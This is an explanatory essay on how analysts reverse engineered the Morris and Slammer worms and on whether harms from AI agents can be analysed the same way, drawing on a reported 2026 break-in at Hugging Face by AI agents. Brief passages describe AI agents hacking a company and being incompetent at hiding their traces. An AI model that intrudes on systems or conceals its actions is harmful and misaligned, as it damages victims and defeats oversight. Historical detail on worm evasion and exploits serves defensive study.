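# Reverse Engineering of Computer Worms and Whether AI-Driven Harms Can Be Analysed the Same Way

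## What does it mean to take a worm apart?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a person's help. A computer virus also copies itself, but it needs someone to set it running. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, gives the example of a worm that mails itself to everyone in a person's address book even if that person never opens the email program.

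In 1971, Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research firm BBN, wrote Creeper, the precursor of computer worms, as an experiment. It moved between mainframes on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a later version by his colleague Ray Tomlinson left copies behind as it went. Worms became a public concern in November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, lost control of one he had released. Many others followed, including Slammer in 2003 and WannaCry in 2017. Even a worm with no destructive instructions does damage, because its copies use up network capacity. Anyone who controls a worm on a million machines can also read the data stored on them or use them all to attack one target.

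Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions by examining the program itself, without its source code or its author's notes. By the usual account, analysts did this to the Morris worm in about two days and to Slammer and WannaCry within hours, and used what they learned to protect machines the worms had not yet reached. Whether analysts could do the same for harms caused by AI became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (language models that use tools to take actions, such as running commands, over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the break-in the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm.

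### A worm ten bytes long

A processor carries out simple instructions one after another, such as fetching a number, comparing it with another, or jumping to a different place in the list. Each instruction is a short run of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. These numbers are machine code. People seldom write machine code directly. Morris wrote his worm in the programming language C, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine code. The translation drops the programmer's comments and often the names that indicated what each part was for.

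Imagine a processor with a single storage slot and five possible instructions, each two bytes long. Imagine also that many machines of this type run a faulty program that listens on port 7, a port being a numbered entrance for network traffic, and that the faulty program runs anything it receives. A worm for these machines could be ten bytes long:

| Bytes | Instruction | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
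| 10 00 | Put today's day of the month in the slot | Checks the date |
| 20 0D | Unless the slot holds 13, skip the next instruction | Sets the trigger |
| 30 00 | Sound the beeper | Annoys the owner |
| 40 07 | Send this whole program to another machine's port 7 | Spreads the worm |
| 50 00 | Go back to the start | Keeps it going |

(0D is thirteen in base sixteen, the notation in which programmers usually write bytes.)

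Those ten bytes determine what every copy will do. A copy in Oslo and a copy in Lima contain the same numbers, and both processors interpret them the same way, so each copy beeps on the 13th and stays silent on the 14th. The two can behave differently at a given moment, because it can be the 13th in Oslo while it is still the 12th in Lima, but the rule that connects circumstances to actions is the same in both.

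An analyst who has accounted for all ten bytes also knows what the worm will never do. No instruction in the table touches a file, so no copy will ever delete one. People badly want to know this during an outbreak. In 1988 the administrators of infected machines could see that something was spreading but had no idea whether it would go on to do anything worse.

The guarantee would be weaker if the program had two more bytes, meaning "fetch further instructions from a distant server and run them". The analyst could then say only that each copy will do whatever the server's owner decides next. The Stration worms of 2006 worked much like this. Infected Windows machines downloaded new variants from servers that the worm's makers controlled. A program on those servers generated the variants, perhaps one every thirty minutes at the peak.

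### Capture, read, run, defend

Analysts first need a specimen, which is the harmful thing itself in a form they can examine. Worm specimens are easy to get because a worm spreads by delivering a complete working copy of itself to every victim. An analyst can copy one from an infected disk, a computer's memory or recorded network traffic, or can leave a decoy machine exposed until a worm infects it.

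Analysts then read the worm's code. Disassembly translates machine code (the left-hand column of the toy worm's table) into readable processor instructions (the middle column). A program does most of this by looking up each number, though on real processors it can be hard to tell where instructions end and stored data begin. Decompilation then translates the instructions into a higher-level programming language. For the toy worm, the result would be roughly "repeat forever: if the day is 13, beep; send a copy to port 7". No tool recovers the lost comments in the right-hand column, so the analyst has to work out that the bytes 40 07 are the spreading routine from what the instruction does and where it sits.

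A practised reader can infer from a worm's code how skilled its author was and whether the code was finished. Dark Reading's *25 Years After* quotes one assessment of the Morris worm that attributed the code to "someone clever but not particularly gifted" and judged it unfinished because it contained mistakes that a careful programmer would not make.

Analysts also run the specimen on a machine with no connection to any real network and record which files it changes and which connections it attempts. This is quick and works on code too tangled to read easily, but it misses behaviour that the test doesn't trigger. An analyst who ran the toy worm on the 5th of the month would only see it copy itself. To see the beep, they would have to set the machine's clock to the 13th, which they would know to try only after reading the second instruction. Analysts therefore use both methods, and what they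 learn from one suggests what to try in the other.

Finally, analysts use the findings to build defences. For the toy worm, a filter (a rule that makes network equipment drop certain traffic) could block everything bound for port 7. A signature (a pattern used to recognise a known attack) could be a string of the worm's bytes. A patch would correct the faulty program so that it no longer runs whatever it receives. Repairing an infected machine would only require stopping and deleting the worm, because the analysis shows that nothing else needs undoing.

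The choice of pattern matters because a vandal can change some bytes without stopping the worm. If 0D became 0E, the worm would beep on the 14th but spread as before, evading any signature that included that byte. But if the vandal changed the port number, the worm would no longer reach the faulty program. A part that must stay the same in every copy for the attack to work is called an invariant, and good defences rely on invariants. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* makes the same point about real outbreaks, noting that traditional worms exploit one fixed flaw or a fixed set of flaws, so organisations could defend themselves with patches.

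### Fixed and readable

All this was possible because the toy worm's code is fixed and readable. Fixed means that every copy runs the same instructions, and readable means that an analyst can say what each instruction is for. Ordinary worms have both properties, which is probably why people tend to confuse them, but a program can have either one without the other.

| | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
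| **Fixed** | An ordinary worm | A neural network with frozen weights |
| **Not fixed** | A worm that re-encodes itself | AI agents choosing actions as they go |

Before each jump to a new machine, a worm that re-encodes itself replaces its instructions with different ones that have the same effect. Its copies therefore differ, and a signature made from one may miss the next. (A milder kind only scrambles the stored program differently each time. Once unscrambled, the main body is identical in every copy, so these worms sit somewhere between the two rows.) The variation makes more work for the analyst, but one copy is still enough to work out what the worm's parts do. One of those parts is the rewriting routine, and reading it shows the rule the changes follow and the range of disguises to expect.

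A neural network is hard to analyse for a different reason. It is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers, fixed once training ends, that determine how it responds. Two computers with the same weights perform the same arithmetic on the same input. (A chatbot's answers vary mostly because its operator adds a random draw to the choice of words.) An analyst can state every step exactly, such as multiplying one value by −0.82 and adding the result to another. If the network were laid out like the toy worm, the left and middle columns would be complete and the right-hand column would be blank. No programmer chose −0.82 for a reason; training adjusted it along with what may be billions of other weights, and its effect depends on all the rest. Interpretability research tries to fill in the blank column by explaining a network's behaviour from its internal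 workings.

AI agents run on frozen weights, so at the lowest level they are fixed too. But the victim of an attack cares about the commands the agent issued, and those depend on the goal somebody gave it, what it found on the machine, chance, and sometimes messages from other agents. Two agents with identical weights and goals may break into two companies by different routes, and an analyst has no list of instructions in which to look up why. Investigators may have a transcript, which records one agent's actions, their results and often its written reasoning. The transcript covers what happened in that run, but unlike the ten bytes, it doesn't contain the rule for what would happen next time.

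Hybrids already exist in the laboratory. TechTarget describes a University of Toronto prototype that spreads like a worm but queries language models to find each machine's weaknesses, then tailors its attack. Its behaviour varies a great deal, but it can use only known weaknesses, so ordinary patching can reduce the range of attacks available to it. Its attacks are therefore partly predictable, even though they are not fixed in advance.

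### Four tests

Being fixed and readable doesn't guarantee that analysis will help anybody. For that, four questions need a yes:

1. Do analysts have a specimen?
2. Can they account for all it does?
3. Can they apply the findings to every copy?
4. Do they finish in time?

Readable code helps analysts give a full account of a worm, and fixed code helps ensure that their account of one copy holds for the others. They also need a copy to study. Every site that a worm infects has one and can study it without anyone's permission. An AI model that runs on its developer's servers never reaches the victim, who can study only the traces it leaves. For example, Hugging Face had a log of the attackers' actions with more than 17,000 events, and used language models of its own to reconstruct the timeline, according to a statement quoted in *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026).

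Whether an analysis is fast enough depends on the worm as much as on the analyst. Three hours is excellent for a worm that takes a week to spread. If the worm takes ten minutes, three hours is too late to prevent infection, though the analysis still helps with the clean-up. Analysts may work out in an hour how a worm spreads, which is enough to write a filter, and not learn what else it does until the next day.

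Here, "legibility" means all four together, or how far people other than the author can find out how a harm worked, from the evidence they can get, in time to act. It matters that other people can do this, because a developer may be able to examine a model that nobody else can.

### Why it matters whether AI harms are legible

One influential view of AI policy emphasises coping with harms after they start. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare two strategies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as export controls, licences, or a ban on releasing model weights to the public. Resilience, in a definition they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens,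 is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In practice, it means preparing so that harms do less damage when they occur, for instance through early warning systems and duties to report incidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation for two main reasons. They think nonproliferation is unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think it creates single points of failure, because if only a few models exist, a flaw in one exposes every product built on it. They cite the worms that hit Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as an example of this danger. But they grant that some measures that build resilience, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared.

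Recovering from a harm seems to depend on understanding it. If so, the case for resilience is weaker wherever AI harms are hard to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor never say outright that recovery depends on understanding, and the claim should not be attributed to them, though their 2025 essay comes near it in places. The essay attributes the weak regulation of social media partly to the difficulty of tracing harms to the product, which is much easier to do with cars. It lists the ability to examine a system's internals as an advantage for defenders, but one whose value depends on the system's design and on investment in interpretability. It also warns that letting AI systems complete larger tasks unaided will reduce legibility and control.

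The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) restates an earlier argument and discusses worms directly. It describes resilience as improving the capacity to respond to and recover from AI risks, and offers the history of cybersecurity as evidence that this works. It argues that society dealt with worms without restricting access to computers or the internet. It credits payments to people who report flaws, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and better patching, but does not list reverse engineering. It also admits that the transition was painful and that attackers had the upper hand for a time.

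It is partly fair to leave out analysis, because developers can use automated testing to find and close a hole before any worm uses it, and an owner can wipe a computer and restore a backup without knowing what infected it. But a restored computer with the same hole can catch the same worm again. If the hole was unknown beforehand, somebody has to identify it, and somebody also has to find out whether the worm stole files or left a way back in. Recovery therefore depends most on understanding the worm when the attack is new, which is also when preparation helps least.

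*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay written after the attack on Hugging Face, continues this argument. It concedes that the earlier work underestimated how fast AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. It also argues that neither training a model to behave nor restricting what it can reach helps against a malicious user, which leaves defences further downstream, and resilience. As evidence that events are still unfolding gradually, it notes that the misbehaviour of AI agents became public while they were still "incompetent at hiding their traces". Analysts of worms had more dependable evidence, because a worm must put its instructions on the victim's machine to run there, however skilled its author. An agent working from elsewhere has to leave only traces of what it did, and a more capable one may leave fewer.

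## How was the Morris worm decoded in 1988?

Robert Morris's worm began to spread on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988. By Friday afternoon, analysts at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, had turned its machine code back into C. The usual figure of two days is about right, but it can mislead, because administrators had what they needed to keep the worm out before either group had finished decoding it.

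Several participants wrote accounts detailed enough to check against one another. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) give an hour-by-hour history of the work at MIT, in which both took part. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* tells the story from the perspective of the Berkeley group, to which he belonged. Spafford (1991), who worked at Purdue University and ran the mailing list on which the analysts traded findings, gives a third chronology in *The Internet Worm Incident*.

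### Thirty-six hours or eight days

According to Cornell's mail logs, Morris launched the worm at 5:01:59 pm Eastern time. Some investigators thought he had started it from a machine at MIT instead, and Spafford lists that machine as infected at about 6 pm, so the elapsed times below could be off by about an hour.

| Eastern time | Since launch | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov, 5:02 pm | 0 | Launch | Eichin and Rochlis |
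| 11:40 pm | 6 h 38 min | Berkeley identifies two of the worm's ways in | Seeley |
| 3 Nov, 5:58 am | 12 h 56 min | Keith Bostic of Berkeley posts the first fix | Eichin and Rochlis |
| 8:07 am | 15 h 5 min | Edward Wang of Berkeley works out a third way in, through the "finger" service | Spafford |
| About 6 pm | 25 h | MIT works out the finger attack for itself | Eichin and Rochlis |
| 9 pm | 28 h | MIT has decoded the worm's text strings | Eichin and Rochlis |
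| 10:18 pm | 29 h 16 min | Bostic posts a repair for the finger service | Eichin and Rochlis |
| 4 Nov, after midnight | 31 h | Serious decompiling starts at MIT | Eichin and Rochlis |
| 3:40 am | 34 h 38 min | The worm runs on MIT's test network | Eichin and Rochlis |
| 5 am | 36 h | MIT finishes decompiling | Spafford |
| 5:45 am | 36 h 43 min | MIT and Berkeley exchange code | Eichin and Rochlis |
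| 9 am | 40 h | Berkeley finishes decompiling | Spafford |
| 3:36 pm | 46 h 34 min | Ted Ts'o of MIT announces that both groups have taken the worm apart | Seeley |
| 11 Nov, 3:38 am | 8 days 11 h | Berkeley installs a complete source with comments | Seeley |

The accounts mostly agree to within a few minutes. Seeley uses Pacific time, three hours behind Eastern, so his 7:18 pm for the finger repair matches MIT's 10:18 pm. Spafford has 7:19 pm Eastern, so he probably copied a Pacific time without converting it. The accounts do conflict on when code was exchanged. Seeley places it around 9 pm on Thursday, while Eichin and Rochlis record a failed attempt at 2:20 am on Friday and a successful one at 5:45. The MIT account is more detailed and probably better.

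MIT had C code for the worm after about 36 hours, but Seeley says the full decoding took a week. The intense part of MIT's work took one night. When the team had the code, on Friday morning, it knew that the worm was harmless to data but, by its own account, had no clue why the worm had spread so fast. The full decoding produced more than 3,200 lines of C with comments, so people had also filled in what each part was for.

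### What arrived on a victim's machine

The worm infected only two makes of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, running Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system or a close relative. It had three ways in:

- Sendmail, the program that handled mail, had a debugging option that let a sender address a message to a command instead of a person. Many sites had left it switched on.
- The finger service, which answered questions about a machine's users, did not check the length of the questions it received.
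- Users chose weak passwords, and machines kept lists of other machines whose users they would admit without one.

However the worm broke in, it then sent over a 99-line C program, which the victim's own compiler translated. This program fetched the main part of the worm, which was already compiled, with one version for each make of computer. Finally, the victim's linker joined the compiled code to the system's standard libraries to make a program that could run.

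Morris had tried to keep analysts from obtaining a copy of the worm. Once a copy was running, it deleted its files from the disk and kept them only in memory, in scrambled form. It also stopped Unix from saving its memory if it crashed. It ran under the name "sh", the name of the ordinary command interpreter, so that a busy administrator would overlook it. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a new process, so that no single process used a suspicious amount of computing time.

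None of this delayed people for long, because the worm kept sending new copies of itself. On Thursday at 1:30 pm, two MIT network managers took both versions from infected machines in the university's Statistics Center. That evening Ts'o and Stan Zanarotti, members of a student computing group, captured another copy and an image of the memory from a running machine.

### The first fix came before the analysis

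Two Berkeley staff members noticed an unusual load on their gateway soon after the worm reached it, at about 10 pm on Wednesday. The attack on sendmail was easy to recognise because the mail program logged most of it. Bostic, who worked in the group that distributed Berkeley's Unix, posted his first fix at 5:58 the next morning (Spafford and Seeley both give 5:54). The post told administrators how to disable sendmail's debugging option and advised them to rename the compiler and the linker.

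The second piece of advice was the better one. At that hour nobody at Berkeley knew about the finger attack, and MIT would not start decompiling in earnest for another 18 hours. But whichever way the worm got in, it called the victim's compiler and linker by their usual names, and it couldn't build itself without them. These calls were an invariant of the attack, so an administrator could block the worm by making the two programs unavailable under those names, without knowing how it got in, what it did afterwards or who wrote it. Eichin and Rochlis call the measure drastic and somewhat inconvenient for users, but effective, even against entry routes that nobody had yet found.

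Disabling sendmail's debugging option alone did much less. At 2:50 pm on Thursday, staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines with a repaired sendmail, and Spafford posted a warning. He complains that people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known for more than 12 hours that the repair wasn't enough and had never said so publicly.

Purdue found a second simple defence by looking at captured copies. The worm always tried to build its program under the name "sh" in a particular temporary directory, after deleting any file of that name. Its delete command did not remove directories, so an administrator could block the worm by creating an empty directory called "sh" there. Staff thought of this at about 4 pm and confirmed it, after repeated attempts, at 9:20 pm, though an attacked machine still wasted processor time compiling worms that could never start.

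Another early idea for stopping the worm failed because it was based on a partial reading of the code. When two copies met on one machine, one was chosen at random to stop, and it set a variable named "pleasequit". Somebody suggested adding this variable, already set, to the system's libraries so that every new copy would start out marked to stop. According to Eichin and Rochlis, this did almost nothing, because a copy checked the variable only at the end of a long loop, and only after trying more than ten words from its built-in list against the users' passwords. Seeley calculated that such a copy would still run for at least 15 minutes and attack at least eight machines.

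### The finger attack and the lost mail

The finger service set aside 512 bytes for an incoming request and read it with a library function that did not check its length. A longer request spilled into neighbouring memory, where the program stored the address of the next instruction to run. The worm sent a request that overwrote this address, so that the program ran instructions contained in the request.

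Wang worked this out at Berkeley at 8:07 am on Thursday and mailed it to a colleague, Mike Karels. Spafford and Seeley say the message went unnoticed for about 12 hours. Eichin and Rochlis say nobody read it until the crisis was over.

MIT therefore had to solve the problem again. At about 6 pm Ron Hoffmann, of the university's network group, saw an attack coming from a machine whose sendmail was safe. The worm on it was running under the user name "nobody", which only one network service, finger, used, so it had almost certainly got in through finger. Bill Sommerfeld, a programmer working with the MIT group, then read the source code of the finger program, found the unchecked request, and wrote a harmless attack of his own that sent back the word "Bozo!". Hoffmann and Sommerfeld worked this out without reading the worm's code. Eichin and Rochlis note that every site that made quick progress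 had the Unix source code.

Two programmers at Purdue found the same flaw at about the same time. Spafford says that a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university, but according to the MIT account, they sent it to Spafford and Bostic, who missed its importance in the rush. Liudvikas Bukys of the University of Rochester posted a detailed description at 7:21 pm, more than 11 hours after Wang had the answer. Bostic's repair followed at 10:18 pm. It arrived corrupted, according to Spafford, and many sites didn't have it until Friday.

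Morris had telephoned Andy Sudduth, an acquaintance at Harvard, and at 3:34 am on Thursday Sudduth had anonymously posted three steps for stopping the worm. One was to switch off or repair the finger service. Eichin and Rochlis remark that only the worm's author could have known about the finger attack at that time. But the message had to pass through a relay that was down for most of the crisis, because its operators had shut it off to fight the worm.

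The message left Harvard at 3:34 am on Thursday and reached MIT at 5:59 am on Saturday, more than 50 hours later. Eichin and Rochlis, who reprint the delivery stamps with these times, put the resulting delay at 20 hours plus another 6. They seem to have subtracted the clock times and overlooked the change of date. Seeley's "almost two days" is much closer.

Many administrators had cut off mail as soon as they heard that the worm spread by mail. MIT's Media Lab did so on Wednesday night and told users that the ban would last until someone found a cure and a way to announce it without email. Eichin and Rochlis think this was a serious mistake. The worm could still get in through finger or with a guessed password, and cutting off mail kept repairs from reaching the site and any others that relayed their mail through it. The warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 am on Thursday took until 9 pm to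 reach the University of Maryland.

Disconnecting from the network protected a site but also cut it off from other sites. MIT and Berkeley could work together only because they never disconnected.

### A night of decompiling

Ts'o and Zanarotti started on Thursday evening with the worm's text. Programs usually contain readable strings, such as the names of files they open and commands they send, which give a quick idea of what they do. Morris had masked his strings by combining each character with the number 129 using exclusive-or, an operation that flips certain bits of the character. Repeating the operation with the same number restores the original. For example, the letter s (115 in the computer's character code) becomes 242, and applying 129 to 242 gives 115 again. The students found the number, decoded some strings by hand, and by 9 pm had written a program that decoded the rest. The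 list of 432 likely passwords stayed hidden for a while because Morris had masked it in a different way. Eichin and Rochlis say that the masking delayed them, "but not for very long".

Morris had also left in many of the names he had given his routines. A routine is a section of a program that does one job and that other sections can call on. One of the worm's was called "cracksome", and it did indeed crack some passwords at each call. Eichin and Rochlis found it astonishing that these names had survived compiling and made sense. (Seeley's group worked with fewer of them and made up names for the rest.)

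The students had put together much of the main routine when they joined a larger group after midnight. Eichin had recently been reverse engineering other programs and had slept until late afternoon, so he divided up the work. Because each routine takes inputs and returns a result, several people could work on different routines at once and fit them together later. By 2:04 am, Zanarotti had a version of the main routine that compiled. At 2:45 Eichin started on the routine that checked for other copies of the worm. It had puzzled the Berkeley group, and he finished it at 3:28. Meanwhile, Ts'o had worked out how another routine built its list of targets.

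The MIT team did most of the decoding by hand, with a disassembler and the processor's manual. The Berkeley team had special tools that Dave Pare had brought.

An analyst who decompiles a program into C can check the translation by compiling it and comparing the result with the original machine code. If the two match, the translation is right. The MIT team made such a match one of its aims from the start.

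Analysts can also save time by recognising routines from standard libraries, since they then know what the code does without reading it. On the MIT team, Ts'o and a colleague wrongly concluded at 3:17 am that the worm's password-encryption routine was the same as the one in the C library. Both routines gave the same results, but Morris's was much faster. When Seeley timed them on the 271 passwords from his department's machine, the standard routine took 54 seconds and the worm's took less than 6.

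The speed mattered because the worm broke into accounts by encrypting guesses and looking for a match in the machine's password file. A team that believed the worm used the standard encryption routine would have underestimated how quickly it could guess passwords by a factor of about nine. There was a clue at the time, because nobody could explain why Morris would include a copy of a routine that every victim's machine already had. Eichin and Rochlis acknowledge the error in a footnote, writing, "Not everything you do at 3:00am turns out to be right."

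### Watching it run

A second group at MIT wanted to watch the worm run. By 1 am on Friday they had set up a test network, which they called the "virus net", with two workstations and a PC that recorded traffic. Its only connection to the rest of the network was a bridge, a device that let them limit what passed. Complete isolation would have been safer, but the workstations relied on file servers and other services elsewhere on the network, and nobody wanted to take the time to build a test network that could run without them.

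The experimenters then couldn't get the worm to infect the target. It quit silently unless it received certain file names when it started. Seeley thinks this precaution may have been meant to slow down people experimenting with it. The experimenters had to wait until their colleagues had decompiled enough of the worm to tell them which names it needed, and it ran at 3:40 am. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which had built a monitoring system and concentrated on watching the worm run, could not infect its test machine until Saturday, even with help from Berkeley.

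Once the worm was running, the group saw it try every gateway (a machine that links networks) it could find, first by telnet, mail and finger and later through the remote-login services. At 4:22 am, as it attacked another machine in yet another way, Rochlis said it felt like the film *Aliens*.

Watching the worm run also helped with code that was hard to interpret. Some routines were meant to attack addresses chosen at random, but a check appeared to make them give up before they attacked anything on the local network. Seeley's group noticed what looks like the same fault but said they might have misunderstood it. Eichin and Rochlis suspected that these routines did not work, and their monitoring never detected an attack on a random address. Two separate readings of the code and an experiment support the same conclusion, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

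Observations could also be wrong. On Thursday evening the students had found the address of a Berkeley machine called ernie in the worm, so copies of the worm might have been reporting to someone there. Late that night people at MIT thought they saw messages going to ernie and replies coming back. Tim Shepard, a graduate student, had recorded a great deal of traffic that morning on a network with infected machines. He checked it and reported within an hour or two that he had found no unusual traffic to ernie.

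One copy of the worm in fifteen was supposed to send a single byte to ernie, a computer at Berkeley, but Morris had confused two kinds of network connection, so the byte never left the infected machine. The messages that people at MIT thought they had seen were never sent. Nobody found out what the byte was for. Seeley mentions a theory that it was meant to throw suspicion on Berkeley, and Spafford suggests Morris may have meant to count infections from there.

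The worm's best-known statistic, that it infected 6,000 machines, is unreliable. On Thursday night two MIT managers told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 machines and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 had caught the worm. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. Spafford later put the share below 5 percent, which would be fewer than 3,000.

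### What the finished code could settle

For most of Thursday the victims mainly feared that the worm was quietly altering or destroying files while they looked for a cure. By 1 pm Shepard and a colleague had established that it had changed no files on one computer at MIT, but this was little evidence of what it had done on other computers or might do the following week. Managers at one institution were so frightened that they wiped every disk that had been online.

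The decompiled code contained no instruction to damage data on any machine and nothing set to trigger later. The worm also did not send the passwords it guessed back to its author. At noon on Friday, 43 hours after the launch, MIT's representatives could tell a room full of reporters that the worm had not destroyed data or tried to. Decompiling the worm did little to stop it, because the repairs were already out, but it showed the owners of infected machines that they had very little to clean up.

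Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, gives the best reason to trust this result. He studied two decompilations, which he describes as completely independent, and a disassembly of the VAX version. All three agreed except in minor details, and one of the decompilations, when compiled, matched the original worm apart from insignificant differences.

These checks catch different mistakes. If a tired reader mistakes one routine for another, a second reader probably won't make the same mistake, so comparing their versions would expose an error like the one at 3:17 am. Agreement between MIT and Berkeley would count for less because they had swapped code on Friday morning and so were not fully independent. Compiling the result and comparing it with the specimen catches translation errors that both readers share. Neither check can establish the purpose of the byte for ernie.

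Spafford concluded that the worm was benign in intent, provided that only one version existed. An attacker could have released one version across the internet and a special one on a few chosen targets. Spafford thought this highly unlikely, given the code and the circumstances, but nobody had organised a comparison of specimens from different sites. Even careful decompilation describes only the copy being analysed, so his assumption that every other copy was the same rested on his judgement.

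His phrase "benign in intent" also claims more than the code can show. In 1991 he wrote, more carefully, that nobody could work out Morris's motive from the program. The evidence is mixed. One copy in seven skipped the random draw that decided which copies would shut down, and so could not be retired. Spafford thought this was probably the main cause of the overloaded machines. It could have been a mistake, or a way to stop defenders from killing the worm with a fake copy. The 99-line program had room to fetch 20 files but fetched only three, so Morris may have planned something bigger. Seeley lists careless errors that suggest an unfinished experiment escaped. He also lists the measures against detection and the choice of a poorly guarded machine to start from, and he has little sympathy for the worm's author.

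### The argument over publishing the code

By Saturday 5 November, the MIT team had received private requests for its decompiled source, and people on Spafford's mailing list were arguing about whether such code should be released. The team decided not to release it, but openly explained how the worm worked, down to the individual routines. They argued that writing a new worm from a description takes considerable skill, while adding a destructive line to finished source code and compiling it takes hardly any, and many machines still had the security holes. The MIT professor Jerry Saltzer pressed for releasing the code eventually, and the team was willing to consider it once sites had had time to make repairs.

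On 8 November about 50 people met at the invitation of the National Computer Security Center, the US government body responsible for computer security. Its chief scientist was Morris's father. The attendees agreed not to give their reverse-engineered code to the public. The next evening Rich Kulawiec of Purdue offered the mailing list his disassembler and its output for the worm. The Center telephoned several people at Purdue, the matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file.

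Eichin and Rochlis thought the Center had chosen the wrong target, because any infected site could easily produce a disassembly, and a disassembly was far less useful to a vandal than C code that compiles. The affair also led journalists to believe a second outbreak had begun. They had heard that code was circulating and telephoned MIT, where a student had to tell them there was no new outbreak.

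Seeley was less sympathetic to secrecy. He wrote that the worm was already public, since it had sent copies of itself to hundreds or thousands of machines, and that a decent programmer could repeat his group's work in about a week. Spafford agreed that withholding the source could only be a temporary measure, and noted that it also kept the code from software vendors and administrators who wanted to be sure they had fixed every security hole. As a compromise, his 1988 report describes the worm in full but includes almost none of its source code.

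The MIT team's distinction seems sound to me, since the delay only had to last until people had installed the repairs. It couldn't have lasted forever. By 8 December Spafford knew of at least eleven decompiled versions and was sure that at least ten times as many existed or were on the way. Some vendors had still not issued their fixes.

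## Was Slammer understood in time to stop it?

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Analysts had published readable versions of its machine code by about noon UTC, so the usual claim that they dissected it within hours is right. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines in its first ten minutes. The first public message identifying it as a worm came about an hour after it started.

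### One packet and a short loop

The worm attacked Microsoft SQL Server 2000, a database program, and MSDE, a reduced version of it. Both listened on port 1434 and failed to check the length of certain requests, the same kind of mistake that let the Morris worm in through the finger service. David Litchfield, of Next Generation Security Software, found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. On 29 July, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes security warnings, issued an advisory about flaws in SQL Server (CERT/CC, 2002). Administrators therefore had six months to protect their systems, but many did not.

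The whole worm was 376 bytes long and, with headers, fitted into a single 404-byte packet. *SQL Sapphire Worm Analysis* (Maiffret, 2003), written for eEye Digital Security, describes everything it did in six steps. The worm looked up the Windows functions it needed, read how many milliseconds had passed since the computer started, and opened a connection for sending. It used that number to calculate an address, sent a copy of itself there, and went back to calculate the next address, repeating this until somebody stopped the program. None of the steps wrote anything to disk.

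Slammer sent a complete copy of itself in every packet, even to machines it couldn't infect, so analysts didn't need an infected machine to get a copy, as they had with the 1988 worm. Bacarella (2003), in *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*, posted a recording of one such packet to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. The target computer's reply, also in the recording, showed that no program was listening on port 1434.

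### What the mailing lists show

Operators of large networks were sharing observations on another mailing list, run by the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). In the thread *Level3 routing issues?*, one operator reported seeing the traffic start at 05:30:08 UTC, another, signing as hc (2003), said a router had locked up, and Burnett (2003) named the port. In *New worm / port 1434?*, Vig (2003) called the cause a worm, and Ashdown (2003) replied with advice on blocking it. Stewart (2003) described an infected server in *SQL Server Worm?*.

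H D Moore (2003) and cstone (2003), who had each disassembled the worm, replied to Bacarella's warning on Bugtraq. (H D Moore is not the David Moore who helped measure the worm's spread.) Fuller accounts from that day include Internet Security Systems' *Microsoft SQL Slammer Worm Propagation* (2003), CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) and Murphy's *Sapphire SQL Worm Analysis Complete* (2003). The times in the table are when people sent their messages.

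| UTC | Since 05:30 | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:19 | 50 min | An operator names port 1434 | Burnett |
| 06:32 | 1 h 2 min | A message calls it a worm that hits SQL Server | Vig |
| 07:03 | 1 h 33 min | Advice to block the port in both directions | Ashdown |
| 07:11 | 1 h 42 min | Warning reaches out beyond network operators | Bacarella |
| 07:50 | 2 h 20 min | An infected server shows no new files and is quiet after a restart | Stewart |
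| 11:49 | 6 h 19 min | Disassembly without comments | H D Moore |
| 11:56 | 6 h 26 min | Brief account of the flaw and the infection cycle | Internet Security Systems |
| 12:07 | 6 h 38 min | Disassembly with comments | cstone |
| 15:11 | 9 h 42 min | eEye's step-by-step analysis on Bugtraq | Maiffret |
| 17:01 | 11 h 32 min | CERT/CC advisory | CERT/CC |
| 23:52 | 18 h 22 min | An independent analyst declares his analysis complete | Murphy |

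Other people may have finished a disassembly before H D Moore did. Maiffret sent out eEye's analysis in an earlier message stamped 4:33 am with no time zone, which would be seven hours after the outbreak began if the time was Pacific, or four hours if it was Eastern. A copy of Wikipedia's article *SQL Slammer* mentions an analysis by the security company Symantec timestamped 07:45, which would be earlier than any of these, but the Symantec analysis in the article's references is dated 28 January.

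Operators found the port number in their traffic more than four hours before the first firmly dated disassembly. The port was an invariant, like the toy worm's, so filtering it worked against every copy. As in 1988, the most useful instruction for defenders went out before anyone had finished reading the code.

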